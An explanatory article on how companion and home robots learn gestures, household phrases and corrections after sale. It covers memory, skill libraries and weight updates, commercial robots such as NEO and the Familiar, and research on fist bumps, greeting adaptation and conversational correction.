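# Robots that learn expressions and gestures from the people they serve

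## What does it mean for a robot to keep learning after it is sold?

A companion robot is meant to live with people or attend to them, and to interact with them socially. Some keep learning after a customer takes them home, picking up a greeting, a family phrase or a correction from whoever is around. A fictional example is Baymax, the inflatable healthcare robot in Disney's animated film *Big Hero 6* (2014). In one scene, Hiro, a fourteen-year-old robotics prodigy, teaches Baymax to bump fists. According to The A.V. Club's *EW’s oral history of the Baymax fist bump from Big Hero 6*, Baymax gets the movement right but the accompanying sound a bit wrong.

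Hiro also changes Baymax more crudely, by adding and removing chips. Hiro's late brother Tadashi built the robot for healthcare, and its original chip carries his name. In the scene in Kinolab's *Teaching Baymax to Fight*, Hiro adds a chip with a fighting program. Later, in anger, he pulls out the healthcare chip and orders Baymax to kill the man he blames for Tadashi's death. Baymax obeys until one of Hiro's friends puts the chip back. Removing the chip changed what Baymax was willing to do to a person, whereas the fist bump only added a small habit.

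Real robots aren't divided as neatly as two chips, but the same distinction applies. *Learning in deployment* means any lasting change in a robot's behaviour that comes from its use after release, whether the change happens at once or arrives in a later update. A robot that follows an instruction once and then loses it has not learned in this sense, and neither has a robot that gains an ability its makers wrote without drawing on its use.

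A robot's *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that turns what the robot senses, such as camera images, into motor commands. A *large language model* is a neural network trained to predict what comes next in text, and robots use one to converse and plan actions. Both store what they have learned in their *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights of a trained model by training it further.

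### Four places to keep a lesson

Suppose a family of science-fiction fans calls its living room "the bridge" and wants its robot to salute when it enters. The robot could store part of this lesson in any of four places.

A robot can pick up a new expression most quickly within the current conversation. A language model typically bases each reply on the exchange so far, so once somebody has explained what the bridge is, the robot can understand "take this to the bridge" in the next sentence. The model itself does not change, and it loses the explanation when the conversation ends or grows longer than it can take in. Strictly speaking, this is not learning in deployment, because nothing lasts, although it may feel exactly like teaching to the person talking.

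To use the phrase again tomorrow, the robot needs a *stored memory*, a record kept outside the model's weights that the software adds to the model's input when it seems relevant. The record might be a single line about what this family calls its living room. The software finds records by *retrieval*, which means picking the ones most similar to the present situation, and it can miss a useful one. A record in plain words is easy to read and delete, provided the manufacturer lets the owner see it.

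A sentence in a memory file doesn't specify how the motors should lift an arm for the salute, so that part of the lesson could go into a library of skills, a collection of separate behaviours that the robot can call up by name. Each entry might be a recorded movement, a short program or a small policy for one task. One way to add an entry is *learning from demonstration*, which means deriving a behaviour from examples of a person performing it. In *kinesthetic teaching*, the person demonstrates by moving the robot's limbs by hand. If the family tires of the salute, somebody can delete that entry without changing the rest of the robot.

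Learning by changing a model's weights is messier. Training runs examples through the model and adjusts these numbers slightly each time to bring its output closer to the examples. The same weights take part in many behaviours, so it is very hard to identify the ones that hold the salute, and a change meant for one greeting may affect other behaviours. Training on new material can also cause *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities. A common precaution is *rehearsal*, mixing old examples into the new training.

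| Where the lesson sits | How fast it changes | How long it lasts | Other robots of the same make | Inspecting and undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | At once | Until the conversation ends or outgrows the model's input | No | Easy to read; a fresh conversation clears it |
| Stored memory | Seconds to minutes | Until somebody deletes or overwrites it | Only if the maker copies it | Easy to read if it is in plain words; single records can go |
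| Library of skills | Minutes for a recorded movement, longer for a skill that needs training | Until somebody removes the entry | Yes, if the maker copies the skill and the bodies match | Easy to play back; single skills can go |
| Model's weights | Usually hours to weeks | Until the next change to the weights | Yes, every robot that gets the update | Hard to read; the maker can restore an old version, losing the other changes too |

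Designers can depart from these usual arrangements. A company could, for instance, pool memories across robots or fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each household. A phrase from one household could also reach every robot of that make if the company saves the family's conversations and later trains on them.

### At once, or in the next update

*Online learning* means learning from each new piece of data as it arrives, while the system is in use. Saving the note about the bridge is a very simple case. A slower method is for a company to collect recordings from its robots, train a new version of the model on them and send that version out. An owner may struggle to tell the two apart, since either way the robot does something it couldn't do before. The delay in the slower method leaves time for *vetting*, in which a person or a test checks a lesson before it can change behaviour. Online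 learning leaves no time for this unless the designers add a delay.

Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, describes how AIR, a humanoid it unveiled in November, learns a factory job. A human operator controls the robot from the first shift, the company records every run, and its software trains on the recordings until AIR can do the task without the operator, typically within a month. The company says other robots can then use what one robot has learned. AIR is not a companion robot, and the month is the company's own figure, but it gives some idea of how long this slower kind of learning takes.

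NEO, a home humanoid made by 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, relies on a similar arrangement. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced it on October 28, 2025, at a price of $20,000, or $499 a month for a subscription that would ship later. In April, 1X (2026) reported that full-scale production had begun at its factory in Hayward, California. It said the first robots were going to its own laboratory and home tests, with the first customer shipments planned for 2026. SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* adds that employees had priority for the early units, which they tested in their own homes.

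NEO learns new chores mainly through 1X's Expert Mode. The owner books a session, then gives a 1X employee access to the robot by voice command or phone. The employee wears a virtual-reality headset, sees the home through the cameras in the robot's head, and steers the robot through the job while its ear lights show a different colour. This is learning from demonstration with a remote teacher. Jang and colleagues present it as a way of "helping NEO learn while getting the job done", and the hope is that the robot will need less help with similar work next time.

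According to SMARTmania, every session improves the base model that NEO runs on. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* cites 1X's answers to customers, in which the company says that data from real tasks goes into NEO's "base intelligence" and that owners can opt out of contributing. So the lessons seem to go into weights that many robots share. An owner who books a session on folding towels is then contributing to a general ability to fold towels, and it is far from obvious that the shared model would retain that family's way of folding them.

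NEO would probably learn a household phrase differently from a physical skill. Jang and colleagues describe a built-in language model for conversation and a memory that lets the robot recall earlier conversations and adapt its responses over time. If that works as described, NEO could know what "the bridge" means by the next day but still have to wait months to get better at handling towels.

1X also says that NEO learns from video. In January 1X (2026) set out the technical idea. Many current robot policies start from a model trained on images and text and add a component that predicts actions, and they need tens of thousands of hours of costly robot data to manage tasks that people find simple. 1X's alternative is a *world model*, here a network that learned from video to generate what is likely to happen next. In the company's announcement of the same day, 1X (2026) described the steps:

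1. The user gives a spoken or written request.
2. The model takes the current camera view and generates a video of the robot carrying the request out.
3. A further model, which 1X calls an inverse dynamics model, works out the movements that would produce that video.
4. The robot makes those movements.

The company showed the robot ironing a shirt and opening a sliding door, though its dataset contained no examples of either task. SMARTmania reports that the model still had trouble with pouring and drawing, and that it needed twelve seconds of computing to plan five seconds of movement.

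Bernt Børnich, the founder and chief executive of 1X, called this the start of NEO's ability "to teach itself to master nearly anything you could think to ask". But performing a new task is different from learning. A robot that uses an existing model to iron a shirt on request may have done something new without changing. If its weights and records stay the same, it will approach the next shirt in the same way. It learns in deployment only when an attempt changes those weights or records. A company spokesperson was more careful than Børnich in a TechCrunch article of January 2026, *Neo humanoid maker 1X releases world model to help bots learn*, explaining that today's NEO does not capture a video, receive a prompt and perform a new task right away. It learns through updates, in which the video goes back into the model and the improved model then goes out to the whole network of robots.

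How well any of it works in a customer's home is still unclear. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* recounts that when The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO at 1X's headquarters in October 2025, an operator in a headset controlled everything the robot did. Børnich has since said that NEO would do most tasks by itself in 2026, though he conceded that the quality would not be great at first. The Journal's trial came before the world model, so it is poor evidence of what the robot can do now, but better evidence of how much the early product relied on a human operator.

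### Changes that only look like learning

1X promises on its product page, *NEO*, that with continued use the robot "learns and unlocks new capabilities". Learning differs from unlocking, but an owner who sees only the result can easily confuse them. For example, SMARTmania reports that NEO arrives with cooking blocked entirely. If 1X later lifts the block and the robots start to cook, owners may think they learned from months in the kitchen, when the cause could just as well be a changed setting.

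A manufacturer could also make a robot seem to learn by scheduling its new abilities in advance. A robot pet might greet its owner with one word in the first week and whole sentences by the fourth, though nobody had taught it anything. One rough check is to compare two robots of the same make in very different homes. If both gain the same sentence on the same day, the households had little to do with it. However, a scheduled feature and an update trained on data from other people's homes would both reach every robot at once, so telling them apart requires knowing what went into the update.

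Personality raises the same problem, because buyers can choose one ready-made. The American manufacturer Realbotix offers its Series 1 companion robots, due for delivery in the second half of 2027, as four characters named Aria, Mila, Dave and Amar, each with its own voice and style of interaction. The robots can also connect to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Switching between these models could change a robot's manner more than months of talking to it, again without the robot learning anything.

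### A personality that is said to develop

Familiar Machines & Magic, led by former iRobot chief executive Colin Angle, makes a stronger promise about character. Angle unveiled a prototype of the company's four-legged robot, the Familiar, in New York in May 2026. The press release, partly reproduced in Robotics Center (2026), describes a touch-sensitive coat, cameras, microphones and a small onboard model that combines vision, audio, language and memory. The pet-like robot is designed for adults and is meant to seek its owner's attention and encourage a better daily routine.

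The public has mostly read the claim about personality in journalists' words. BBC Science Focus' *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* describes a companion whose personality develops as the relationship deepens. In the same article, the company more modestly calls it a system "designed to adapt and interact with people in ways that feel natural". Fox News reports that the Familiar is designed to build memory over time and that its personality "may become" more distinct with use. For example, it might learn when the household eats dinner and later tap a paw to remind someone to get moving.

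A robot could keep learning after it is sold by adding to its memory, without any change to its weights. The Robot Report describes a compact model that interprets faces, gestures and tone of voice, and a "behavior engine", trained on thousands of short narrative scenes, that chooses a response based on the robot's personality, its memory and the situation. Angle said that all of this runs on the robot itself. With such a design, two Familiars with identical weights would still come to behave differently in different homes, because the same engine would be working from different records. The published descriptions don't specify whether the robot also adjusts its weights, or a few numbers that represent its temperament. Clearing the memory of a Familiar that has spent a year with one family would be a decent test, because only the habits stored in its records would disappear.

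## How does a robot learn a fist bump?

A fist bump is harder to learn than the family's salute on "the bridge" because the robot has to meet another person's fist. People hold out their fists at different heights and speeds, so a robot that repeats the same movement every time, as it can with the salute, will often miss.

### Meeting a moving hand

The robot has to work out where the person's fist is going, bring its own fist there at about the same moment, touch without shoving, and then pull back. If it waits for the person's fist to stop before it starts moving, it will probably be late. *Human-Robot Handshaking* (Prasad, Stock-Homburg and Peters, 2021) reviews a series of Japanese handshake experiments in which people preferred a robotic arm that responded about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds after they offered a hand. To respond that quickly to a fist bump, the robot has to start while the person's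 arm is still moving, so it has to predict where the fist will stop.

*Robotic Affection* (2026) explains that people shaking hands feel and react to both forces that press straight into the skin and shear forces, which drag along it. A fist bump is simpler because it has no grip and the touch is usually shorter, but a stiff robot arm can still hit the person too hard if it moves too fast.

### Rockets and parachutes

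In *Imitating by Generating*, Bütepage, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues (2019) asked two people in motion-capture suits to wave, shake hands and perform two elaborate types of fist bump, for about six minutes per gesture.

In the "rocket", the partners touch fists low down, then raise their hands together to shoulder height. The leader's hand is the rocket, with fingers pointing up. The follower keeps a hand underneath and wiggles the fingers downwards to represent the flames. In the "parachute", the partners touch fists high up. The leader then opens a flat hand to form the canopy, and the follower's fist hangs below it as the passenger. The two hands sway from side to side as they come down to the hip.

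The researchers also taught the gestures to YuMi, a two-armed robot that the Swiss-Swedish company ABB built to work alongside people. They used kinesthetic teaching, with an expert moving the robot's seven-jointed arm by hand while one of the two participants wore the suit and performed each gesture. The robot always played the follower. The researchers left out finger movements, such as the flames in the rocket gesture, because a robot may not have fingers.

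Two people finished a rocket in three to six seconds, but it took eleven to fourteen when an expert guided YuMi's arm. The team collected only ten rockets and eleven parachutes this way. Bütepage and colleagues called the process tedious, so they learned the rhythm of each gesture mainly from the two people, then used the few robot recordings to connect that rhythm to YuMi's joints.

The researchers also tested a robot that simply replayed what its teacher had shown it. For each gesture, they built a statistical average of the robot's demonstrated movements, without accounting for the person in front of it. In the handshake, the replayed arm started at the wrong moment and shook out of step with the partner. Its average error was 0.20 on a scale adjusted for how far each joint moves, against 0.16 for the model that followed the person. This small gap can hide a badly timed start, because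 the error is averaged over the whole movement, but a person offering a hand would notice it immediately.

### How Pepper predicts its half

Prasad, Heitlinger and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Multimodal Latent Dynamics for Human-Robot Interaction*, used the same recordings to teach Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall. They counted 181 two-person movements across the four gestures, and used 149 for training and 32 for testing. Nobody had to guide Pepper's arm, because its shoulder and elbow bend in the same directions as a person's. The team treated one partner as the robot and calculated Pepper's joint angles from that person's arm. They fixed Pepper's wrist at one angle for each gesture.

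The method first compresses the movement. The software processes a quarter of a second at a time, using 90 numbers to represent the positions and velocities of the person's shoulder, elbow and wrist. A neural network called a *variational autoencoder* reduces these to five. Its encoder does this, and its decoder learns to rebuild the original 90 numbers from the five. Most of the 90 rise and fall together when an arm swings, so five can keep the main pattern. A similar network handles the robot's arm.

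The next step is to split each gesture into phases, such as reaching out or moving while in contact. The researchers used a *hidden Markov model*, which describes a sequence as a series of hidden stages (here, the phases), each with its own typical observations and its own chances of leading to the next stage. They gave every gesture its own model with six phases, and the training procedure worked out where one phase ended and another began. For each phase, the model stores the average compressed movement of both partners and, more usefully, how the two tend to vary together, such as how much higher one person usually reaches when the other reaches higher than usual.

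When somebody approaches Pepper, the software can only see the human half. It estimates which phase the gesture has reached, predicts the robot's half from the person's, and decodes the result into joint angles. The core of the prediction is a single formula:

*robot estimate = robot mean + K × (observed human − human mean)*

K is the covariance between the human's and the robot's movements divided by the variance of the human's. The variance measures how much the human's movement differs from one recording to the next, and the covariance measures how much the two partners' movements vary together. If K were zero, the person's movement would not help predict the robot's, and the robot would perform its average movement.

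This example uses invented numbers and only one quantity, the height of each hand at contact. Suppose the human hand averages 1.00 metres and the robot's hand 0.95 metres. The human variance is 0.04 and the covariance is 0.03, so K is 0.03 ÷ 0.04 = 0.75. If a tall visitor holds out a fist at 1.20 metres, 0.20 metres above average, the robot's target becomes 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 1.10 metres.

In practice, Pepper applies the formula to the compressed numbers, using matrices instead of a single variance and covariance. It makes one estimate for each phase and weights each estimate by how likely that phase is. In the version the team later tried on people, the encoder also estimates its uncertainty, and the software adds this to the human variance. Greater uncertainty keeps the robot closer to its usual movement. In the example, an uncertainty of 0.02 would lower K to 0.03 ÷ 0.06 = 0.5 and the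 target to 1.05 metres.

In use, the decoder works from predictions, which differ slightly from the compressed movements it normally rebuilds in training. The researchers therefore trained it on predictions as well. This cut the mean squared error in Pepper's joint angles from 0.161 to 0.018 for the rocket and from 0.265 to 0.088 for the parachute. If the errors are in squared radians, the lower figures correspond to typical errors of roughly 8 and 17 degrees per joint. Bütepage's model, which Prasad's team reimplemented from the published method, had errors of 0.033 and 0.189 on the same two gestures.

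### From a good guess to a touch

In the worked example, the visitor's fist is at 1.20 metres and the robot's is at 1.10. The prediction moved the robot's hand in the right direction, but the hand still missed by ten centimetres. An 8-degree error at the shoulder would also move the fist by about seven centimetres if the arm is half a metre long. Pepper's arm differs in size from a human arm, so even perfectly copied angles can leave its hand in the wrong place.

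Prasad and colleagues fixed this with *inverse kinematics*, which works backwards from where the hand should be to the joint angles that would put it there. Many arm positions would usually work, so the software looks for one that brings Pepper's hand to the person's hand while staying fairly close to the predicted pose. It gives the distance to the person's hand a weight of 1 and the distance from the prediction a weight of 0.01. If we treat the hand position and the predicted pose as simple heights, the target in the example moves from 1.10 metres to about 1.199. The prediction has little effect on where Pepper's hand ends up, but it still helps determine where the elbow goes.

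The correction runs only during the phases that involve contact, which the researchers identified by manually inspecting the trained model. That would be a lot to expect of a family that wants to teach its robot a greeting.

The team also used the phases to make the handshake, but not the fist bump, safer and more comfortable. Once the model detected contact, the software made Pepper's joints less stiff so that the person could move the robot's hand up and down. Detecting contact was difficult because the model had been trained on both partners' movements but now had data from only one, and it sometimes confused reaching with touching. The team added a separate description of the movements it tended to confuse, and blocked the model from returning to the reaching phase once contact had begun.

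### Twenty people and three controllers

Twenty people then tried it, ten with the rocket fist bump and ten with a handshake. Each participant tried three controllers with Pepper in random order, twice each, without knowing which was which. One controller used only inverse kinematics to reach for the person's hand, another used the learned movement without correction, and the third combined the two.

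| Controller | Human-likeness | Timing | Accuracy | Pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the hand | 2.60 | 3.60 | 3.15 | 3.50 |
| Learned movement | 2.45 | 3.45 | 2.55 | 3.40 |
| Both combined | 3.25 | 4.15 | 3.95 | 3.75 |

The figures are average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Most participants ranked the combined controller first, and it was rated significantly higher than each of the other two for human-likeness, timing and accuracy. Ratings for pleasantness did not differ significantly.

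The learned movement alone ranked last. It looked natural but often stopped short of the person's hand. The controller that only reached got to the hand, but with the robot's elbow sticking out and its palm turned sideways, and it kept following the hand until the person had returned to a resting position. The combined controller withdrew at a sensible time because the learned phases include the retreat. Its main flaw was that the robot's hand closed the gap with a visible jump when the correction switched on, which may be why some people still found it awkward.

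These results are weaker evidence about fist bumps than they seem, because the ratings pool both gestures and only ten people tried the rocket. The participants came from a university, were about 28 on average and mostly liked robots already. They were told where to stand and how far to move so that the camera behind Pepper could follow their arms, and Pepper stood on a pedestal to match their height. The software had a separate model for each gesture and could not choose between them, so it never had to tell a fist from an open hand. *SocioGesture* (2026) addresses that separate skill by adding gestures such as the salute to those a robot can recognise.

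Pepper learned its fist bump in a laboratory from recordings of two demonstrators, and its behaviour wasn't adapted from one participant to the next. The model still worked acceptably with 20 other people, which is encouraging because a family robot would also meet guests. But this is evidence about how a manufacturer could prepare a gesture before selling a robot, not about how a robot could learn one from its owners once in use.

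The design also combines features of two of the storage places described earlier. The phase model for the rocket is stored separately, like an entry in a library of skills, so somebody could delete it without affecting the handshake. All four gestures share the networks that compress and rebuild movements, so adding a fifth gesture would require rehearsal to protect the others.

### Taking the robot by the arm

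An owner would prefer to take the robot's arm, show it the movement and see the result a minute later. In *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching*, Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues (2012) tried this with 34 students who had no background in robotics or machine learning. They used Simon, a humanoid upper body whose arms supported their own weight while a person moved them.

The students taught it in two ways. For a *trajectory*, they said "New demonstration", moved the arm through the whole gesture and said "End of demonstration", while the robot recorded the movement. For *keyframes*, they moved the arm to a position, said "Record frame" and repeated this for each position, and the software filled in a smooth path between them. Animators have long worked like this, drawing the important poses first. In both modes, the student could ask the robot to perform the skill and then decide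 whether to demonstrate it again.

Each student taught the robot one gesture in each mode, from a set that included a soldier's salute and a beckoning arm. Of the 34 students, 31 were satisfied after a single demonstration with keyframes and 26 with trajectories. Two animation experts tended to rate the keyframed gestures higher, but the difference was statistically significant on only one of their three scales, closeness to perfection.

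Keyframes probably did well because moving a seven-jointed arm smoothly is difficult, and a trajectory preserves every wobble. But keyframes lose the timing, which a fist bump needs. The software assumed a constant average speed between positions, and some students tried to slow the robot down by recording several nearly identical frames. According to the review *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025), guiding a robot by hand lets it capture timing and force directly from the person. Akgun and colleagues proposed a hybrid in which the teacher sets some positions and demonstrates other stretches in full. For a rocket, an owner could set the raised arm as a keyframe and demonstrate the launch.

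One demonstration was often enough, partly because these gestures involved no partner. A salute doesn't require the robot to touch anything, so it succeeds if the teacher likes how it looks. When the same students taught tasks with a definite goal, such as closing a box without moving it, they gave about twice as many demonstrations and still often failed.

People may find it easier to start from a rough version. In a later round, 22 students edited a goal-directed skill that the researchers had made slightly wrong on purpose, and 14 fully succeeded, compared with 10 when they created the first version themselves. The editing round always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Still, a manufacturer could reasonably supply a plain fist bump and let owners adjust it.

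### Teaching Baxter to clap

Fitter and Kuchenbecker came closer to live teaching with real contact in *Teaching a Robot Bimanual Hand-Clapping Games via Wrist-Worn IMUs* (2018). They invited 24 people to play clapping games with Baxter, a human-sized research robot. A participant wore motion sensors on both wrists and mimed a sequence of eight moves to a metronome. Baxter's software identified each move, and the robot then played the sequence back against the person's hands.

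Baxter learned the order of the moves but no new moves. The researchers had already posed its arms for each clap and trained the software to recognise ten moves using recordings of ten other people. Baxter didn't adjust to the height of its partner's hands, so people mostly had to adjust to the robot, and tall participants found some claps awkward.

The recognition software identified 97.0% of moves in the earlier test recordings but 85.9% in live play, mostly because people's timing varied. If mistakes were independent, the chance of getting all eight moves right would drop from about 78% to 30%. Participants also saw Baxter perform extra and duplicated moves, and one asked the robot whether it was drunk. The researchers removed those moves before calculating accuracy, so even the live-play figures are generous.

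In one round, the researchers scripted Baxter's improvement, with two mistakes in its first attempt, one in the second and none in the third, to see how people would respond to a robot that got steadily better. A later round used the real software. Participants rated Baxter's performance much lower when they were teaching it, yet in the free play at the end, 11 chose only to teach it, 4 only to learn from it and 7 to do both.

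### Newer robots, larger collections

Two systems from 2026 learned contact gestures from large collections of human movement. In *Learning Whole-Body Human-Humanoid Interaction from Human-Human Demonstrations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid about 1.3 metres tall. They found that copying a person's joint movements onto its smaller body could make the robot close its hand on empty air during a handshake. Their method adjusts the copied movement to preserve the distances between the two partners. The policy then uses separate components for when and where to act.

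In simulation, the robot completed 61.3% of handshakes and 40.7% of high-fives. High-fives fell to 22.2% without the timing component, and handshakes fell to 32.3% without the spatial one. But the results don't fully support separating the two components. A version with neither completed 51.6% of handshakes, more than the version missing only the spatial component, and a more ordinary network did slightly better than the full system on high-fives. The team also ran the gestures on a real G1 but gave no success rates.

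Shibata, Amaya and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction*, did report them. Their G1 used only its own sensors, while Pepper needed an external camera. They first trained a policy in simulation with full information about the partner's body. A second policy then learned to imitate the first using only the robot's joint sensing and depth view. It also learned to predict the partner's movements when the partner was too close to see properly.

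With an earlier version of this second policy, the real robot succeeded in 31 of 50 trials, ten for each of five gestures, which didn't include a fist bump. The high-five is probably the nearest equivalent, since both involve a brief touch at a precise moment. It was by far the hardest of the five gestures in simulation. Even with a tolerance of 30 centimetres, the robot reproduced 13.1% of the contacts in high-fives, compared with 82.0% in handshakes.

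A household can't supply thousands of recordings, but its robot may be able to start with a model that has already been trained. Prasad and colleagues also recorded 44 movements of the same four gestures, using two ordinary depth cameras instead of motion-capture suits. These were too few to train a good model from scratch, so they fine-tuned their existing model on 33 of them. On the remaining movements, the errors were 0.079 for the rocket and 0.022 for the parachute. The model had already learned both gestures from the larger set, so this doesn't show that 33 examples would teach it a new one.

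## How does a robot learn an expression or a correction from conversation?

A robot may need dozens of recordings to learn a fist bump, but one sentence can be enough to teach it an expression. Suppose the family that calls its living room "the bridge" also says "abandon ship" when it is time for bed. A parent can explain this to the robot in a few seconds. It is harder to get the robot to respond correctly a week later, acting on the phrase when somebody means that it is bedtime but not when somebody is talking about a film.

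### What there is to learn in an idiom

An idiom has a more or less fixed form, a meaning that differs from the literal meaning of its words, and occasions on which it fits. English speakers wish an actor luck with "break a leg", not "fracture a leg". Saying "break a leg" to someone about to have a hip operation would be inappropriate. Somebody who learns idioms from a dictionary learns their form and meaning, but often uses them on the wrong occasions.

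A robot that runs on a large language model has already learned most common idioms, because they appeared many times in the model's training text. At home, it can mainly learn the household's private phrases and when people there use them.

Some private phrases are easier to guess than others. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) tested models on idioms in several languages and scored how readily a model could work out each idiom's meaning from its separate words. For every model and language, the idioms the model got right had higher scores than those it got wrong. For one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the gap was 43% in English. The words "abandon ship" at least suggest that people should leave the room, but somebody would have to explain "Uncle Dieter" if the family used it to mean leftovers.

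Explaining an expression to a language model works well, at least in the short term. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) made up ten expressions, defined them in the model's input and then used them in new ways. In one test sentence, a teacher complains that students who want an AI summary of a novel are "trying to teleport Odysseus". GPT-4o explained that they were taking an efficient shortcut and missing the point of reading the book. It interpreted the new uses of all ten expressions correctly. The test was small, though, and the definitions were already in the input. A home robot might have heard a definition three weeks earlier, and its software would have to find it first.

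### Understanding a phrase and using it

A robot can understand a phrase without using it. *Far Out* (2026) tested language models on Australian and Indian English slang. Their average accuracy was at most 0.13 when they had to supply a fitting slang term, but rose to as much as 0.8 when they could choose from a list. Part of this gap probably comes from the tasks, since a sensible free answer can still differ from the expected word. But the models' wrong answers often had the right meaning and lacked only the regional expression. Such a model might understand "arvo" and still say "afternoon". *KoAGE* (2026) also separately tests models on knowing, learning and coining new Korean words.

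A family may want the robot to understand an expression but not use it. Parents might be glad if the robot could follow their teenager's slang, but appalled if it started to talk that way. IBM's question-answering system Watson picked up swearing after its developers gave it the Urban Dictionary, a website of user-written slang definitions. If a stored note gives only the meaning of a phrase, whether the robot uses the phrase depends on the model. The family could settle this by adding, for example, "but don't say it yourself", if the software saves that too.

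### A robot dog and a robot that bowed

Robots learned words from people long before they had language models. In *AIBO's first words*, Kaplan and Steels (2000) taught Sony's robot dog AIBO the names of objects, such as a ball, through short exchanges they called language games. A person drew the robot's attention to an object and named it. The robot later tried the word out, and the person confirmed or corrected it. AIBO had no body of text to start from, so it had to learn both the word and which camera images the word covered. Kaplan and Steels argued that it needed a person for this, because a robot could not communicate using the categories it formed from images alone.

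The humanoid ARMAR-IIIb already had its greetings and had to learn when to use them. In *A Novel Greeting Selection System for a Culture-Adaptive Humanoid Robot*, Trovato, Zecca and colleagues (2015) gave it greeting habits from sociological studies of Japan, then introduced it to people in Germany. It could bow, nod, raise a hand, shake hands or hug, and it had six kinds of spoken greeting. One was "otsukaresama desu", which Japanese speakers use to thank a colleague for their effort. The researchers translated it literally into German, which has no such greeting.

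The robot used a table of weights to choose the greeting with the highest weight for the situation. Each situation combined features such as the person's gender, their relative status, how well they knew the robot and whether they met at work, plus the time of day for spoken greetings. The participant then rated the greeting from 1 to 5. If the rating was 3 or lower, they also wrote down what would have been suitable, and in what situation the robot's greeting would have been right.

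An earlier paper about the gestures alone, by Trovato, Do and colleagues, *A novel culture-dependent gesture selection system for a humanoid robot*, gives the rule for updating the table:

*new weight = old weight × (1 + reward × learning rate)*

Suppose the bow has a weight of 0.50 and the handshake 0.35 (these numbers are invented). A participant gives the bow the lowest rating, for a reward of −1, and suggests a handshake, for a reward of +1. With a learning rate of 0.2, the bow's weight falls to 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40 and the handshake's rises to 0.35 × 1.2 = 0.42, so the robot greets the next person in the same situation with a handshake.

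Eighteen Germans met the robot in 30 encounters. By the end, bows had become much rarer and handshakes more common, and hugs had appeared because some participants suggested them. The workplace greeting disappeared. The researchers had also expected more informal greetings but found no significant change. By their measure, the robot's final table of gestures was closer to one based on German studies (a distance of 0.324) than to the Japanese table it started with (0.636).

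The robot learned quickly, but people did much of the work. An operator entered the details of each situation and triggered the greeting, and the participants filled in a form that few families would tolerate. The robot couldn't have learned by watching people's responses instead, because participants who received a bow just raised a hand or nodded, as they would have done anyway.

### "I also need a ladder"

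Bärmann, Kartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental learning of humanoid robot behavior from natural interaction*, replaced the form with ordinary conversation. Their robot was ARMAR-6, a later humanoid from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They used two language models. One, the controller, ran the robot, and the other, the editor, rewrote episodes that had gone wrong. In one demonstration, the user wanted to clean the top of a fridge:

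1. The user asks for help. The software shows the controller the functions it can call, the conversation so far and some stored episodes that resemble the request.
2. The controller writes a line of Python code, such as a command to grasp an object. The software runs it and returns the result, including any error message, before the controller writes the next line. The stored episodes are about cleaning tables and counters, so the robot brings only a sponge.
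3. The user objects: "I also need a ladder." The robot places one in front of the fridge.
4. The user confirms the correction and tells the robot to bring the ladder whenever the surface is high. The controller responds by calling a function named "learn_from_interaction".
5. The editor receives the transcript. It states what the problem was, says what the robot should do next time and writes an improved version.
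6. The software saves the improved version and shows it to the controller when somebody makes a similar request.

Working one line at a time lets the controller recover from small mistakes. If it tries to send the robot to the "counter", which is not a valid name, it receives an error message with instructions to look up the list of locations. It can then pick the right one.

The controller also needs to recognise when somebody is teaching it, and the researchers handled this with stored examples too. The memory starts out with a few episodes in which a user complains and the controller calls the learning function. When a real user complains, the software retrieves these episodes because they are similar, and the controller tends to call the function again. Neither model's weights ever change, because the lesson is stored in memory as an example to imitate.

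That example is partly fictional. *Incremental Learning of Humanoid Robot Behavior from Natural Interaction* (Bärmann, Kartmann and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, includes a transcript in which a user asks for juice, then for a cup, and then tells the robot to bring both at once next time because it has two hands. The editor's version describes an exchange that had not happened yet. In it, the user asks only for juice, the robot takes the juice in its left hand and the cup in its right, and the user thanks it for being much quicker.

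When the researchers saved the original transcripts instead of the editor's invented versions, the robot often repeated the mistakes in the originals, even though these also contained the user's corrections. But the user has confirmed only what the robot did, and doesn't see the invented version before it enters the memory. The software discards that version in just three cases: if the learning call didn't directly follow something the user said, if the editor found no problem, or if the editor changed nothing.

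### Finding the lesson again

A saved lesson helps only if the software finds it at the right moment. ARMAR-6's software uses a separate neural network to turn each sentence into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare two sentences, it multiplies the numbers at each position in their lists and adds up the results, which gives a high score for similar sentences.

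Suppose a family has taught its robot that "abandon ship" means bedtime, and that it should then turn off the living-room lights. The software retrieves this lesson whenever the score reaches 0.70, a threshold invented for this example.

| What somebody says | Similarity to the lesson | Does the lesson apply? |
|---|---|---|
| "Abandon ship, it's nine o'clock" | 0.84 | Yes |
| "Why did the captain abandon ship?" | 0.76 | No |
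| "Everybody off the ship, it's late" | 0.72 | Yes |

The software correctly retrieves the lesson for the first sentence. It also retrieves it for the second, a question a child asks during a film, so the robot may turn off the lights while the film is playing. Raising the threshold to 0.80 would prevent this, but the robot would then miss the third sentence, a variation that any member of the family would understand. No threshold works for all three, because the child's question scores higher than the variation.

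The robot may still avoid the mistake, because retrieval only adds the lesson to the language model's input. A good model may correctly interpret the child's words as a question and simply answer it. However, the lesson is an example of what to do, so it makes the model more likely to use the light switch.

Bärmann and colleagues' software takes the earlier conversation into account as well. It gives each earlier instruction 0.6 times the weight of the one after it:

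*score = latest similarity + 0.6 × previous similarity + 0.36 × the one before that + …*

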